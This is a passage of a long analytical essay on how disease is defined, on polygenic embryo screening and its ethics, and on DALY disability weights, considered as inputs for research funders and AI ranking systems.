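Psychologists usually scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability at scores below roughly 70, if the person also has difficulty with everyday life. About 2% of people score below 70, and moving the line to 85 would raise that to about 16%. On Boorse's account both lines are conventions, so an AI system could calculate how many people fall below any line but couldn't discover the right one.

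Wakefield's account has a different problem. Suppose two men both have an IQ of 75, one because lead poisoning damaged his brain and the other because he inherited an unlucky combination of common gene variants. Only the first clearly has a mechanism that failed. But they may find the same forms and jobs equally difficult, and a treatment that helped one might help the other just as much. It would be strange for a funder to care only about the first man.

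A normativist could count both men as having a disease, but would then have to explain why low intelligence is a medical matter and a bad education isn't. A proponent of the social model would ask why so much of life now requires filling in forms.

### What an AI system could work out from biology

Boorse's account comes closest to a procedure that a machine could follow. A program with measurements of how well each organ works in millions of people could flag every function that falls below a cut-off, but people would have to supply the cut-off and the comparison group. Schramme, who thinks Boorse's theory is the best available, agrees that nobody can "simply read off from nature" which conditions are pathological.

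The program's list would still include conditions that shouldn't necessarily be cured, such as the conscript's flat feet and the infertility of a woman on the contraceptive pill. Boorse would have to call her infertility a self-inflicted disease, though not an illness. He never meant his list as a guide to what to cure. In the 1975 paper, a disease is an illness only if it is serious enough to incapacitate and is therefore undesirable for the person who has it, a reason for special treatment and an excuse for behaviour that others would normally criticise. He later changed his mind about this account of illness, but its distinction between having a dysfunction and having a reason to remove it is sound. He wrote that health is "not unconditionally worth promoting", and people can always ask what good it would do them.

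So a biologist could prove that deafness is a dysfunction, and a deaf person could accept this and still reasonably ask why anyone should spend money on eliminating it. The same is true of the extra chromosome in Down syndrome. Schramme similarly argues that no theory of disease settles whom medicine should treat or who is entitled to public money. He still thinks a theory is useful when people disagree about whether something is a disease at all, and Cartwright's drapetomania shows why. But a research funder also has to decide which conditions warrant treatment and public money.

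### What people choose when they see the results

Developers could avoid the philosophical question with a rule that their systems work only on "medical" traits. Most countries already have a rule like this for embryo selection, in which prospective parents test embryos made by in vitro fertilization (IVF) and choose which to implant. Some companies now sell polygenic tests, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate an embryo's chances of developing heart disease or being tall, for example.

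*Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (2026) examined whether the public draws the same line. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues surveyed 1,467 adults in the United States and 623 in China. *Nature Human Behaviour* had accepted their design and analysis plan before they collected the data, so they couldn't choose their hypotheses to fit the results.

In the American sample of the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, 735 people said whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one from each pair. The last column shows how much less often they chose an embryo with an above-average chance of the attribute than one with an average chance.

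| Attribute | Category in the study | Would test | Drop in choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Medical | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | Non-medical | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | Non-medical | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | Medical | 55% | 19 points |

On average, people were more willing to test for the medical conditions than for the non-medical traits, but only because of heart disease. Fewer people would test for vision impairment than for either low IQ or antisocial behaviour. When they had to choose an embryo, they gave those two traits much more weight than vision impairment and almost as much as heart disease. The Chinese results had the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps.

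Overall, 61% were open to testing for the non-medical traits, more than earlier surveys had suggested. Some of the difference is probably due to wording. Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ and antisocial behaviour, while earlier researchers had asked about selecting for high IQ and prosocial behaviour. People may see avoiding a low score as preventing harm, but seeking a high one as a consumer choice. When Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues asked Americans about screening for "intelligence" in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (2024), only 36.9% approved.

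The choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios implied that polygenic scores for behavioural traits are much better at telling siblings apart than they are. The forced choice is also limited evidence of support for testing, because someone who has to pick one of two embryos with little other information will probably use whatever information she is given, and could still think that clinics shouldn't offer the test. The question about willingness to test is probably a better guide to what researchers should work on, and those answers don't closely follow the line between medical and non-medical traits either.

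Other surveys find a clearer line between conditions and traits. Furrer and colleagues asked about screening for 12 of each, and average approval on a five-point scale was 3.79 for conditions and 2.68 for traits. Approval ranged from 80.6% for cancer to 19.4% for skin colour. Worry about eugenics is a likely reason. In *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening*, Barlevy, Furrer and colleagues (2025) found that among 1,423 Americans, this worry was more strongly linked to disapproval of screening for traits than to disapproval of screening for conditions. In interviews, 27 fertility specialists and 26 IVF patients also tended to associate eugenics with selecting for or against traits.

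The specialists and patients didn't always agree on whether contested conditions were diseases or traits. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* quotes Barlevy and colleagues' observation that some interviewees brought up autism, Down syndrome or learning disabilities when discussing screening for intelligence, and achondroplasia when discussing screening for physical traits.

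### A rule for "medical" traits only

The rule is easy to state, would keep an AI system from working on skin colour, and fits a widespread fear of eugenics. It may be worth having as an outer limit.

But it would not help with the conditions that people dispute. Medical catalogues include deafness, autism and Down syndrome, so a system that followed the rule could work on preventing all three without anyone having to show that prevention would be good. The rule might exclude the man with an IQ of 75 and no brain injury, even if he wanted help. It might also be hard to apply to antisocial behaviour, which Awad and colleagues class as non-medical, although psychiatrists diagnose antisocial personality disorder. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* suggests that the diagnosis's standing as a disorder depends on whether there is an underlying dysfunction.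 And if AI research were limited to diagnosable conditions, companies would have another reason to campaign for new diagnoses, as some people did for ageing.

Severity may explain people's answers better than the medical label does. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* reports that survey participants favoured embryo testing and selection more for microcephaly, in which a baby's head and often brain are abnormally small, than for deafness or low IQ. The participants were educated volunteers, so the result may not hold for the wider public. Julian Savulescu, the senior author of the 2026 study, draws a similar conclusion from his own data and wants policy to consider how a condition or trait affects a child's life, whatever its label. Under that rule, heart disease would easily stay on the list, but including deafness would require evidence about how deaf people's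 lives go.

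## The arguments over prenatal screening and embryo selection

Savulescu's proposal to judge a test by how a condition affects a child's life belongs to a decades-old argument among philosophers, disabled people and religious groups about what prospective parents should do with genetic information. Part of that argument depends on what the tests can detect, which varies a lot between the contested conditions. A laboratory can identify Down syndrome and many inherited forms of deafness quite reliably, but for most cases of autism it can only estimate a probability.

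### What the tests detect

During pregnancy, fragments of DNA from the placenta circulate in the mother's blood. A laboratory can count the fragments from each chromosome, and an unusually large share from chromosome 21 suggests that the fetus has Down syndrome. Laboratories can detect the extra chromosome as early as ten weeks into pregnancy, according to Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026). Doctors normally offer a woman with a positive result a second test, on cells from the placenta or the fluid around the fetus. She may use the second result to prepare for a child with Down syndrome or to end the pregnancy.

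Embryo testing comes before pregnancy, so nobody has to consider an abortion, but it requires IVF. Five to seven days after fertilisation, technicians take five to ten cells from the outer layer of each embryo and copy their DNA. Laboratories can then count the chromosomes, look for a mutation in a single gene, such as the one behind cystic fibrosis, or calculate polygenic scores for conditions that depend on many genes (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025, *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*).

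Single-gene tests work best when parents know what to look for. If both parents carry one copy of a variant that causes deafness only in people with two copies, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies. The parents can have the embryos tested and implant one that doesn't have both.

A polygenic score can't give such a clear answer. To build one, researchers compare the DNA of very large numbers of adults and look for variants slightly more common in people with a disease or trait. Porneso writes that a variant that increases height typically adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre.

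### How much a polygenic score can change

Geneticists usually estimate the benefit with the liability threshold model. It assumes that everyone has a liability to a disease, determined by genes, environment and luck, and that people get the disease if their liability passes a threshold. Parents who pick the embryo with the lowest score reduce their child's expected liability.

The reduction depends first on the score's accuracy, r², the share of variation in liability that the score explains. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, put the upper limit at about 0.1 for most common diseases, and cited an estimate that 0.3 is the most anyone can realistically expect for the foreseeable future.

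The similarity of siblings limits the benefit further. An embryo's score is the average of its parents' scores plus a random part, which depends on which half of each parent's DNA it inherited. Only the random part differs between a couple's embryos. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) explain in *PEStimate* that its variance is r²/2, half the variance of the score in the whole population. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, that is more than most people would guess, and some critics had thought siblings too alike for selection to achieve much.

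Having more embryos to choose from also increases the benefit, but each additional embryo adds less. If r² is 0.1, the scores of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of √0.05, or about 0.22, on a scale where liability in the population has a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 of these standard deviations below the couple's mean, so choosing that embryo lowers the child's expected liability by 1.16 × 0.22, or about 0.26. The lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below, so doubling the number of embryos increases the benefit by about a third.

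For a disease that 5% of people get, the model gives roughly these results:

| Embryos to choose from | Child's risk | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | none | none |
| 2 | 3.7% | 26% | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 2.7% | 47% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 2.2% | 57% | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 1.8% | 64% | 3.2 points |

These figures assume that every transferred embryo will be born, but many won't be. Klausner and colleagues showed that earlier models overestimated the benefit for this reason. If each of five embryos has a 40% chance of being born, the relative reduction in risk falls from 47% to about 23%, because parents often end up with their second or third choice. Parents also gain much less if they only rule out embryos with very high risk scores. Lencz and colleagues found that excluding the top 2% cuts the risk by less than a tenth at the scores' current accuracy,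 since most people who get a disease don't have extreme scores.

Relative risk reductions can be misleading when a disease is rare. In its 2026 paper on polygenic embryo screening, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine gives the example of type 1 diabetes, which affects about 0.34% of Americans. Selection might reduce a child's risk by 35%, but that is a drop of only about 0.12 percentage points, from 0.34% to 0.22%. Around 830 couples would have to screen their embryos to prevent one case.

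A family history can make the same test much more useful. In an example from Lencz and colleagues, one parent has a disease that 5% of people get, and choosing the best of five embryos reduces the child's risk from 10.0% to 5.8%. That 42% relative reduction is not much larger than the one for diabetes, but only about 24 couples would have to screen to prevent one case.

Preventing a case of a condition can change a person very little. Lencz and colleagues had earlier estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest score for IQ would gain about 2.5 points on average. About a third of people with an IQ below 70 score above 67.5, so that gain would lift them over the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. A company could truthfully advertise a one-third reduction in risk, although many of the children it counted as successes would have an IQ of 71 or 72. A program that ranked research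 by the number of cases prevented would also count these small changes as successes.

### The market, the guidance and the law in late 2026

According to *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026), the American company Genomic Prediction was the first to sell polygenic embryo screening, in 2019. Orchid Health now charges $2,500 per embryo, and Nucleus Genomics sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reported that the companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and have helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies.

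Orchid predicts only what it considers health risks, including obesity and autism. Herasight adds height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus will also predict baldness and left-handedness. In December 2026 Nucleus offered tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as traits such as intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Companies can also combine an embryo's risks of many diseases into one score, which requires them to decide how bad each disease is compared with the others.

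Some companies promise far more than 2.5 IQ points. Fechtel's *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) reports that a Herasight scientist claimed a boost of up to nine. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents who picked the highest would gain only about half that over picking at random, and only if they had ten embryos. Many have fewer. Pulitzer Center's *Should Human Life Be Optimized?* (2025) reports that by January 2025 Genomic Prediction had scored about 1,600 embryos for roughly 420 clients, or about four each.

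Professional bodies think companies shouldn't be selling the polygenic tests yet. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine wants clinics to use them only in supervised research and regards selection for traits such as height as outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection* that the practice "has moved too fast with too little evidence". The company Herasight replies in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that its scores can tell siblings apart and are ready for use.

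Both sides could be right about the evidence they cite. A score may correctly identify which of two middle-aged sisters was more likely to get a disease and still be less accurate for an embryo who will reach middle age in the 2070s. Todd Lencz gave the Pulitzer Center the example of a genetic variant that makes people smoke more. Current scores count it as a risk factor for heart disease, but a child born today with the variant might never come across a cigarette.

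Guidance on single-gene tests is much more permissive. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for monogenic adult-onset conditions* (2024) accepts testing for diseases that begin in adulthood, including when a gene only raises the risk. ASRM's *Transfer of embryos affected by monogenic conditions* (2025) generally lets doctors choose whether to help the rare parents who want to implant an embryo with a serious genetic condition, except for life-threatening conditions that severely disable a child early on. Deaf parents who wanted a deaf child could presumably find a willing doctor under this guidance.

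The United States hardly regulates embryo testing or selection. Britain allows embryo tests for around 1,700 single-gene disorders but not for polygenic ones. Peter Thompson, head of Britain's fertility regulator, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that parents can test for a serious condition only if there is a particular risk of it, such as when they are known carriers. British law also forbids clinics to prefer an embryo with a serious abnormality over one without, so deaf parents have less freedom to choose a deaf embryo there than in the United States.

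British clinics are not allowed to act on polygenic results from abroad either. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, fertility clinic founder Cristina Hickman describes two patients who obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company. She argues that the ban didn't stop them but left them without medical advice. Thompson denies that patients automatically have a right to the data. Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P in the UK* disputes this.

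### Procreative beneficence

Savulescu thinks parents have reasons to do more than avoid disease. In 2001 he proposed a principle he called procreative beneficence, under which a couple should choose, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, or at least as good a life as any of the others. He imagined a couple with two embryos whose test results differ only in that one has a predisposition to asthma. In his view, the couple have a reason to choose the other embryo and no reason to prefer this one. If that is right, the same reasoning applies to any trait that affects how well a life goes, and Savulescu thought intelligence was one.

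He and Guy Kahane defended a more careful version in 2009. They described the reason to select as significant but not absolute, so cost, the parents' own interests or harm to other people can outweigh it. They were defending a moral reason, not a legal duty, so other people may try to persuade a couple but the state shouldn't force them. On their view, a condition counts against an embryo only to the extent that it would probably make the child's life worse in the circumstances the child will live in.

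In The Hastings Center's *Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Sheetal Soni and Savulescu apply this thinking to polygenic scores and suggest that parents may be morally obliged to check them. They also want the tests to be widely available, because otherwise only rich families would get healthier children.

The principle's biggest difficulty is that parents can't follow it without a way to rank lives. The asthma case is easy because everything else is equal. D'Agostino imagines choosing between an embryo with a raised risk of melanoma and one more likely to share her green eyes. That choice is still fairly easy, but many real ones would be between, say, a higher risk of heart disease and a higher risk of depression. Savulescu and Kahane can fairly reply that some cases are still easy, and that parents already judge what is good for a child when they choose a school. But people disagree about whether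 deafness is an easy case, and they can't settle that by applying the principle.

The principle also seems to recommend having daughters. According to a 2022 paper cited by the Pulitzer Center, choosing female embryos would reduce the risk of schizophrenia, heart disease, stroke and diabetes by more than polygenic screening does. A defender could accept that each couple has a reason to choose a girl but add that a society with very few men would be bad. That answer seems right for choices of this kind, but it implies that a choice can be reasonable for each couple and still be bad if every couple makes it.

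The strength of the reason depends on how much the child's prospects improve. A reduction of 0.12 percentage points in the risk of diabetes is hardly a reason to go through IVF. The principle gives a stronger reason to a couple who already have several embryos and know that some carry a mutation for a fatal disease.

### Reproductive liberty

Defenders of reproductive liberty think parents can make decisions about screening and selection without anyone having to settle which life is best. The parents go through the pregnancy and raise the child, so the decision is theirs, and anyone who wants to interfere needs a very good reason. "It's not their choice to make. It's yours," Kian Sadeghi, who founded Nucleus, tells customers more bluntly in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*.

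Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, argues that parents may select for non-medical traits unless the choice would shorten the child's life or cause the child pain. Parents also may not act on a belief that some group is inferior, or choose because they are unwilling to love and care for the child.

Liberty permits some choices that procreative beneficence counts against. In 2002 an American couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, became widely known for having a son with sperm from a deaf friend. Both women were deaf and hoped for a deaf child who would share their language and community. Savulescu considered deafness a disadvantage but still argued that couples like them should be free to choose it. A defender of liberty can agree that they should have this freedom without taking a view on whether deafness is a disadvantage.

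The most worrying objection is that new options can make people less free to refuse them. Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist who leads the Hastings Center, told the Pulitzer Center that once a test exists, people are expected to use it. She pointed to research showing that others see women who decline prenatal tests as irresponsible. Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, has predicted that it will become "insane not to screen". Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby", which would make some parents wonder whether they had done enough.

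A defender of liberty can answer that pressure to test is a reason to protect people who refuse, for instance by stopping insurers from penalising them, rather than to ban the test. It would be odd to ban schools because parents feel pressure to choose good ones. But no law can stop relatives and neighbours from disapproving. ASRM adds that autonomy isn't enough to justify widespread use of an unproven technology, since parents need accurate information to make a decision that is really their own. This is a good argument against misleading advertisements, but a weaker one against letting a couple use the test if they understand how little the score can tell them.

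### The expressivist objection

Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, supported a woman's right to have an abortion but objected to selecting against disability. She distinguished between a woman who doesn't want to be pregnant and a woman who wants a child but rejects this one because of a single trait. Asch argued that the second woman lets that trait stand for the whole person, as people do when they discriminate against disabled adults.

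In 1999 Asch and Erik Parens published the conclusions of a Hastings Center project on the subject. They set out the argument, now usually called the expressivist objection, that selecting against a disability expresses a hurtful attitude toward people who have it. They also presented a separate criticism, that parents often base their choices on false beliefs about disabled people's lives. Better information could address this second criticism but not the first.

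The best reply is that wanting to avoid a condition doesn't imply that people who have it are worth less. Christian Ward, who has type 1 diabetes, told NPR that he was screening embryos mainly to reduce the chance of having a child with the disease. He doesn't want a child who is "always thinking about their blood sugar". It would be strange to conclude that he thinks his own life is worth less. Similarly, women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and hardly anyone considers this an insult to people who have it.

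Asch could rightly answer that folic acid protects a child the woman is going to have anyway, while selection replaces one possible child with another. But she accepted abortion, so she couldn't say that the embryo was wronged, and any insult must be to people already alive. Whether the choice insults them depends on the couple's reasons, which outsiders usually don't know. The couple may already have a disabled child whom they love and feel unable to care for two.

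The reply works for most couples, who can keep their reasons private, and I think no reader would take offence at Ward's. It works less well for institutions that publish their reasons, such as a health ministry that calculates how much it will save per birth avoided. Gurcan discusses the view of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee that a screening programme motivated mainly by savings on care gives disabled people the message that they aren't welcome. Whether screening programmes make disabled people's lives worse is a separate, empirical question.

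### Dignity and the embryo

Some opponents think embryo selection wrongs the embryo. Waters and colleagues, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, hold that embryos are human lives and that testing and discarding them denies their dignity. They quote the editor Ari Schulman, who contrasts cancer screening, which helps a patient live, with embryo screening, which prevents disease "by killing the patient". On this view, accurate scores wouldn't make selection acceptable, and discarding an embryo because of a fatal disease is wrong for the same reason as discarding one because of its eye colour.

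Most people who reject this view think that a five-day-old embryo, which has no brain and can't feel or want anything, doesn't yet have the moral status of a child. They can add that many embryos die naturally, and almost nobody treats this as a disaster on the scale of an epidemic. Waters and colleagues could reply that a natural death isn't a killing. More genetic data won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what an embryo is owed.

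Waters and colleagues also fear that parents who choose a child for its traits will find it harder to love the child unconditionally. The bioethicist James Tabery made a similar point to NPR, imagining a parent who says, "We paid for you to be smart." This objection doesn't depend on the status of embryos, so a secular reader can share it. It is much stronger against selecting for IQ than against avoiding Tay-Sachs disease, which kills most affected children when they are very young. It is also a prediction about how parents will behave, and many parents who hoped for a particular kind of child are happy with the one they get.

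UNESCO's committee accepts some medical uses of genetic technology but opposes selecting for non-medical traits because it thinks this endangers the equal dignity of all human beings. Gurcan objects that this view relies on an idea of human nature that some reasonable people reject, and that laws in a diverse society should rest on reasons that reasonable people can share. He also thinks that people's equal status doesn't depend on how their parents chose their genes, so if others treat a person as inferior because of a gene, the remedy is to stop the discrimination. That seems right in principle, but it may be little comfort to disabled people in countries where they still face discrimination.

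### The non-identity problem

Suppose a couple have two embryos, one of which would become a deaf girl and the other a hearing boy. They choose the boy. Their choice doesn't save either child from deafness, because the girl will never exist and the boy was never going to be deaf. If they had chosen the girl, she couldn't complain that they had made her worse off, since her only alternative was not to be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, which arises whenever a choice affects which people will exist.

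The problem undermines any claim that selection benefits the child. Nucleus advertises IVF "to give your baby the best start", but choosing a different embryo gives the parents a different baby. Soni and Savulescu make a similar mistake when they write that screening can give babies a health advantage. Critics of Duchesneau and McCullough made the opposite mistake if they said that the couple had harmed their son by choosing a deaf donor, because he wouldn't have been born with another donor. The exception is a life so full of suffering that it is worse than no life at all, and a few of the diseases that single-gene tests detect may cause such a life.

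Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence withstands the objection that selection benefits no child, because it compares the lives that possible children would have and does not claim that any of them would benefit. Parfit had proposed a similar principle, that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. Some philosophers find Parfit's principle hard to accept because nobody is worse off. But if a woman would have a seriously ill child by conceiving now and a healthy one by waiting two months, most people think she should wait, even though she would then have a different child. Their judgment is good evidence for something like Parfit's principle.

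The non-identity problem strengthens the case for reproductive liberty, because people who want to restrict parents' choices usually appeal to harm to the child, which the problem makes harder to establish. It doesn't affect the expressivist objection, which is about people who are already alive. It also doesn't answer Waters and colleagues, because if an embryo is already somebody, the couple are choosing between two existing individuals, and the one they discard loses its life. The worry about demanding parents remains too, because parents can harm a child after birth by how they treat her.

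Treatments avoid the problem. A child who gets gene therapy for deafness is the same child before and after, so she can benefit from it or object to it. Editing an embryo's genes would probably be similar, because a clinic would change the embryo instead of replacing it. D'Agostino reports that researchers at Columbia University edited early human embryos in 2026 with much less damage to the chromosomes than in earlier experiments, though the method isn't ready for use in reproduction.

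### From a couple's choice to a research agenda

Parfit also described a choice, much like a research funder's, between two medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for an illness that disables the child and treat those who have it. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those with a different illness to wait two months. Each would lead to the same number of healthy children being born instead of disabled ones. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, although only the first benefits particular children. Someone who thinks a benefit must be a benefit to somebody would fund the first. An AI system that ranks projects by cases prevented would rank the two equally, as Parfit did, but its developers would probably not have considered the question.

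A funder also has to weigh the reason to select embryos against the claims of people who are already ill or disabled. Better embryo tests do nothing for a deaf adult who wants to hear or for a man with Down syndrome who has a heart defect. The couple in Savulescu's example can choose the embryo without asthma and leave nobody untreated, but money a funder spends on selection could have paid for existing patients' treatment or support.

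Arguments from reproductive liberty apply poorly to decisions about which research to pursue and fund. Parents are free to choose largely because the pregnancy and the family are theirs, and a research director has no comparable claim to decide what kinds of people will be born. A couple's right to use a test also doesn't oblige taxpayers to pay for its development. Someone who values choice has a reason to fund more options, but those options include treatments and support for parents who decline the test.

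The expressivist objection is stronger against a public funder than against a couple. A funder who lists deafness as a priority for prevention makes a public judgement about deaf people's lives and uses deaf people's taxes to act on it. Taxpayers who think discarding embryos is killing also have to contribute. Neither group necessarily gets a veto, since pacifists also have to pay taxes that fund armies, but the funder owes both groups reasons that a couple doesn't.

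These decisions also have cumulative effects that a single couple can ignore. ASRM warns that selecting against embryos with certain conditions could reduce research funding and clinical experience for people who still have those conditions. In an index that gives points for how common a disease is, as Every Cure's does, successful prevention would slightly lower the priority of everyone left with the condition. A national programme could affect that score, though one couple's decision has almost no effect on it.

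Research determines what parents can later choose, sometimes against the researchers' wishes. In December 2023 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, an international group that studies the genetics of mental illness, criticised Orchid for using its data, according to the Pulitzer Center. The group's founder said the aim was to improve the lives of people with mental illness, not to prevent their births. Orchid denied using the data, but embryo scores come from studies of this kind.

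A funder could pay for a large genetic study of autism to find better ways to help autistic people, and also make it easier to select against embryos likely to become autistic. Suppose more data and better AI raised the r² of a genetic score from 0.1 to 0.3 for a condition that 5% of people have. Choosing the embryo with the lowest predicted risk out of five would then reduce the risk to about 1.4%, compared with 2.7% using the earlier score. Parents could still ignore the scores, but the funder would have helped make embryo selection worth buying, even if it had never considered that use.

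## Aggregation, or adding up everyone's interests

Suppose a research funder can afford only one of two projects, one that would give people 1,000 more years of healthy life and one that would give them 100. If the funder picks the smaller project, people lose 900 healthy years, even if nobody calculates the difference. Committees compare lives whenever they award a grant, even if they dislike doing so. A famous patient or a well-connected charity can sway them, whereas an explicit sum counts a year of life equally no matter whose it is.

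Outsiders can also add up the harm each disease does to check how funders have spent their money. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) describes a 1999 study that compared the NIH's spending on various diseases with several measures of the harm each did. Spending was strongly correlated with DALYs but not with deaths or the number of people affected, and some diseases got far more or far less money than expected from their burden.

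### DALYs and QALYs

Public health officials used to compare diseases mainly by counting deaths. In the 1940s Mary Dempsey noticed that tuberculosis killed many young adults, and proposed counting the years they would otherwise have lived. Her measure still missed conditions that disable people without killing them. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, introduced in 1993, covers both kinds of harm:

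DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Each death adds the number of years the person could still have expected to live. To get the years lived with disability, researchers multiply the number of people who have the condition by its disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. If a disease kills 100 people who could each have expected to live 30 more years, and another 5,000 people live with it at a weight of 0.2, its burden for the year is 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 DALYs.

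QALYs date from the 1970s, and economists use them mostly to measure what a treatment gains. A drug that raises a patient's quality score from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years adds two QALYs. The National Academies point out that nobody has compiled QALYs by disease as thoroughly as DALYs, so Every Cure's language model scored diseases for QALYs lost without a comparably thorough table.

The main source of DALY estimates is the Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation coordinates. People lost about 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, including 193 million to ischaemic heart disease and 157 million to stroke, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025).

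AI already helps people compare these figures with what companies are working on. For the National Academies, the institute had a language model sort more than 44,000 drug products into the study's disease categories. In tests, the model's best setup matched human sorting 98.5% of the time for the broadest categories and 92.8% for the narrowest. The task suits a model because there is usually a right answer about what a drug is for, while disability weights are harder to check.

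### Which of these two people is healthier?

In the 1990s a small group of health professionals set the weights. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) used surveys of the public instead, covering 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people, each with a different condition, and said which one was healthier.

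The researchers inferred the distances between conditions from how often respondents disagreed about which person was healthier, so nobody had to rate a condition with a number. If 95% of respondents think one person is healthier, the two conditions are probably far apart, and if only 55% do, they are close. To fit the results to a scale from 0 to 1, they asked some of the online respondents to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness.

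Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 people from four European countries. Their 235 weights include these:

| Health state | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Mild intellectual disability | 0.043 |
| Asperger's syndrome | 0.104 |
| Blindness | 0.187 |
| Profound intellectual disability | 0.200 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 |
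| Autism | 0.262 |
| Migraine | 0.441 |
| Severe episode of depression | 0.658 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 |

Under these weights, whether deafness ranks above or below migraine depends on how much of the time a person has a migraine. A migraine has about twice the weight of complete hearing loss, but only during an attack. Someone who has a migraine a tenth of the time loses about 0.04 healthy years per year, while someone who hears nothing loses 0.215, about five times as much.

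That answer would have been different a few years earlier, because the 2010 version of the study gave complete hearing loss a weight of only 0.033. Salomon and colleagues then added to the description that the person has difficulty communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose more than sixfold. They thought the old description had left out something important, and for many deaf people it had. But a deaf woman whose family and friends sign may have no such difficulty with them. The new weight therefore includes some of the disadvantage that supporters of the social model blame on society.

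The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose just as steeply, from 0.047 to 0.296, after the researchers added incontinence to the description. That change is easier to defend, because the injury causes incontinence no matter who the person lives with.

The researchers deliberately asked who was healthier, not whose life was better. A deaf man, for example, can agree that his hearing sister is healthier and still think his life is as good as hers. The researchers thought people in different societies were more likely to agree about health than about how good a life is, since the same impairment can damage a life more in a country without health insurance. Anyone who ranks research by DALYs therefore adds the assumption that lost health is what matters.

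People agreed fairly well. In every survey except the one in Bangladesh, the results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results. But high correlations can hide large differences in particular weights, and doubling the weight of a condition that kills nobody doubles its burden. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people in Japan, whose weights correlated highly with the global ones but differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 health states.

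### Two conditions and two rankings

Differences between groups within one country can matter just as much. Suppose there are two conditions that don't shorten life. Condition A affects 10,000 people. The public gives it a weight of 0.10, but people who have it give it 0.02. Condition B affects 2,000 people, and everyone gives it a weight of 0.30.

| | People affected | Weight | DALYs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
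| Condition A, public's weight | 10,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Condition A, patients' weight | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Condition B | 2,000 | 0.30 | 600 |

A is the greater burden with the public's weight of 0.10, but B is three times as great as A with the patients' weight of 0.02. Averaging the two weights doesn't settle which burden is greater, because A and B tie exactly at the average, 0.06.

Salomon and colleagues review the arguments about whom to ask how bad a health condition is. People who have a condition know it best, but they may know little about the conditions they must compare it with, and they may have adapted so well that they underrate what they lost. Professionals have seen many conditions from the outside. The usual argument for asking the public is that policy in a democracy should reflect citizens' views. That is a good reason to let citizens decide how much to spend on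 health, but a weaker reason to trust their guesses about what a condition is like over the reports of people who have it.

A ranking program can do the multiplication for every disease in a second, but the multiplication doesn't determine which weight to use. The program could report that A outranks B only if A's weight is above 0.06, so that people know what they are arguing about.

The size of a burden also doesn't show how much good research would do. Suppose the same grant would remove a tenth of A's burden or a quarter of B's. With the public's weight, the grant would remove 100 DALYs from A or 150 from B, so B is the better choice even though A's burden is larger. A careful aggregator would add up what each project is likely to achieve, which is much harder to estimate than the burden.

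### The health scores sold to parents

Companies that test embryos do a similar sum for one possible child at a time. *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* describes an "Embryo Health Score" as roughly the embryo's predicted risk of each disease, weighted by how much the disease shortens life. The paper argues that doctors and patients need a single number to rank embryos.

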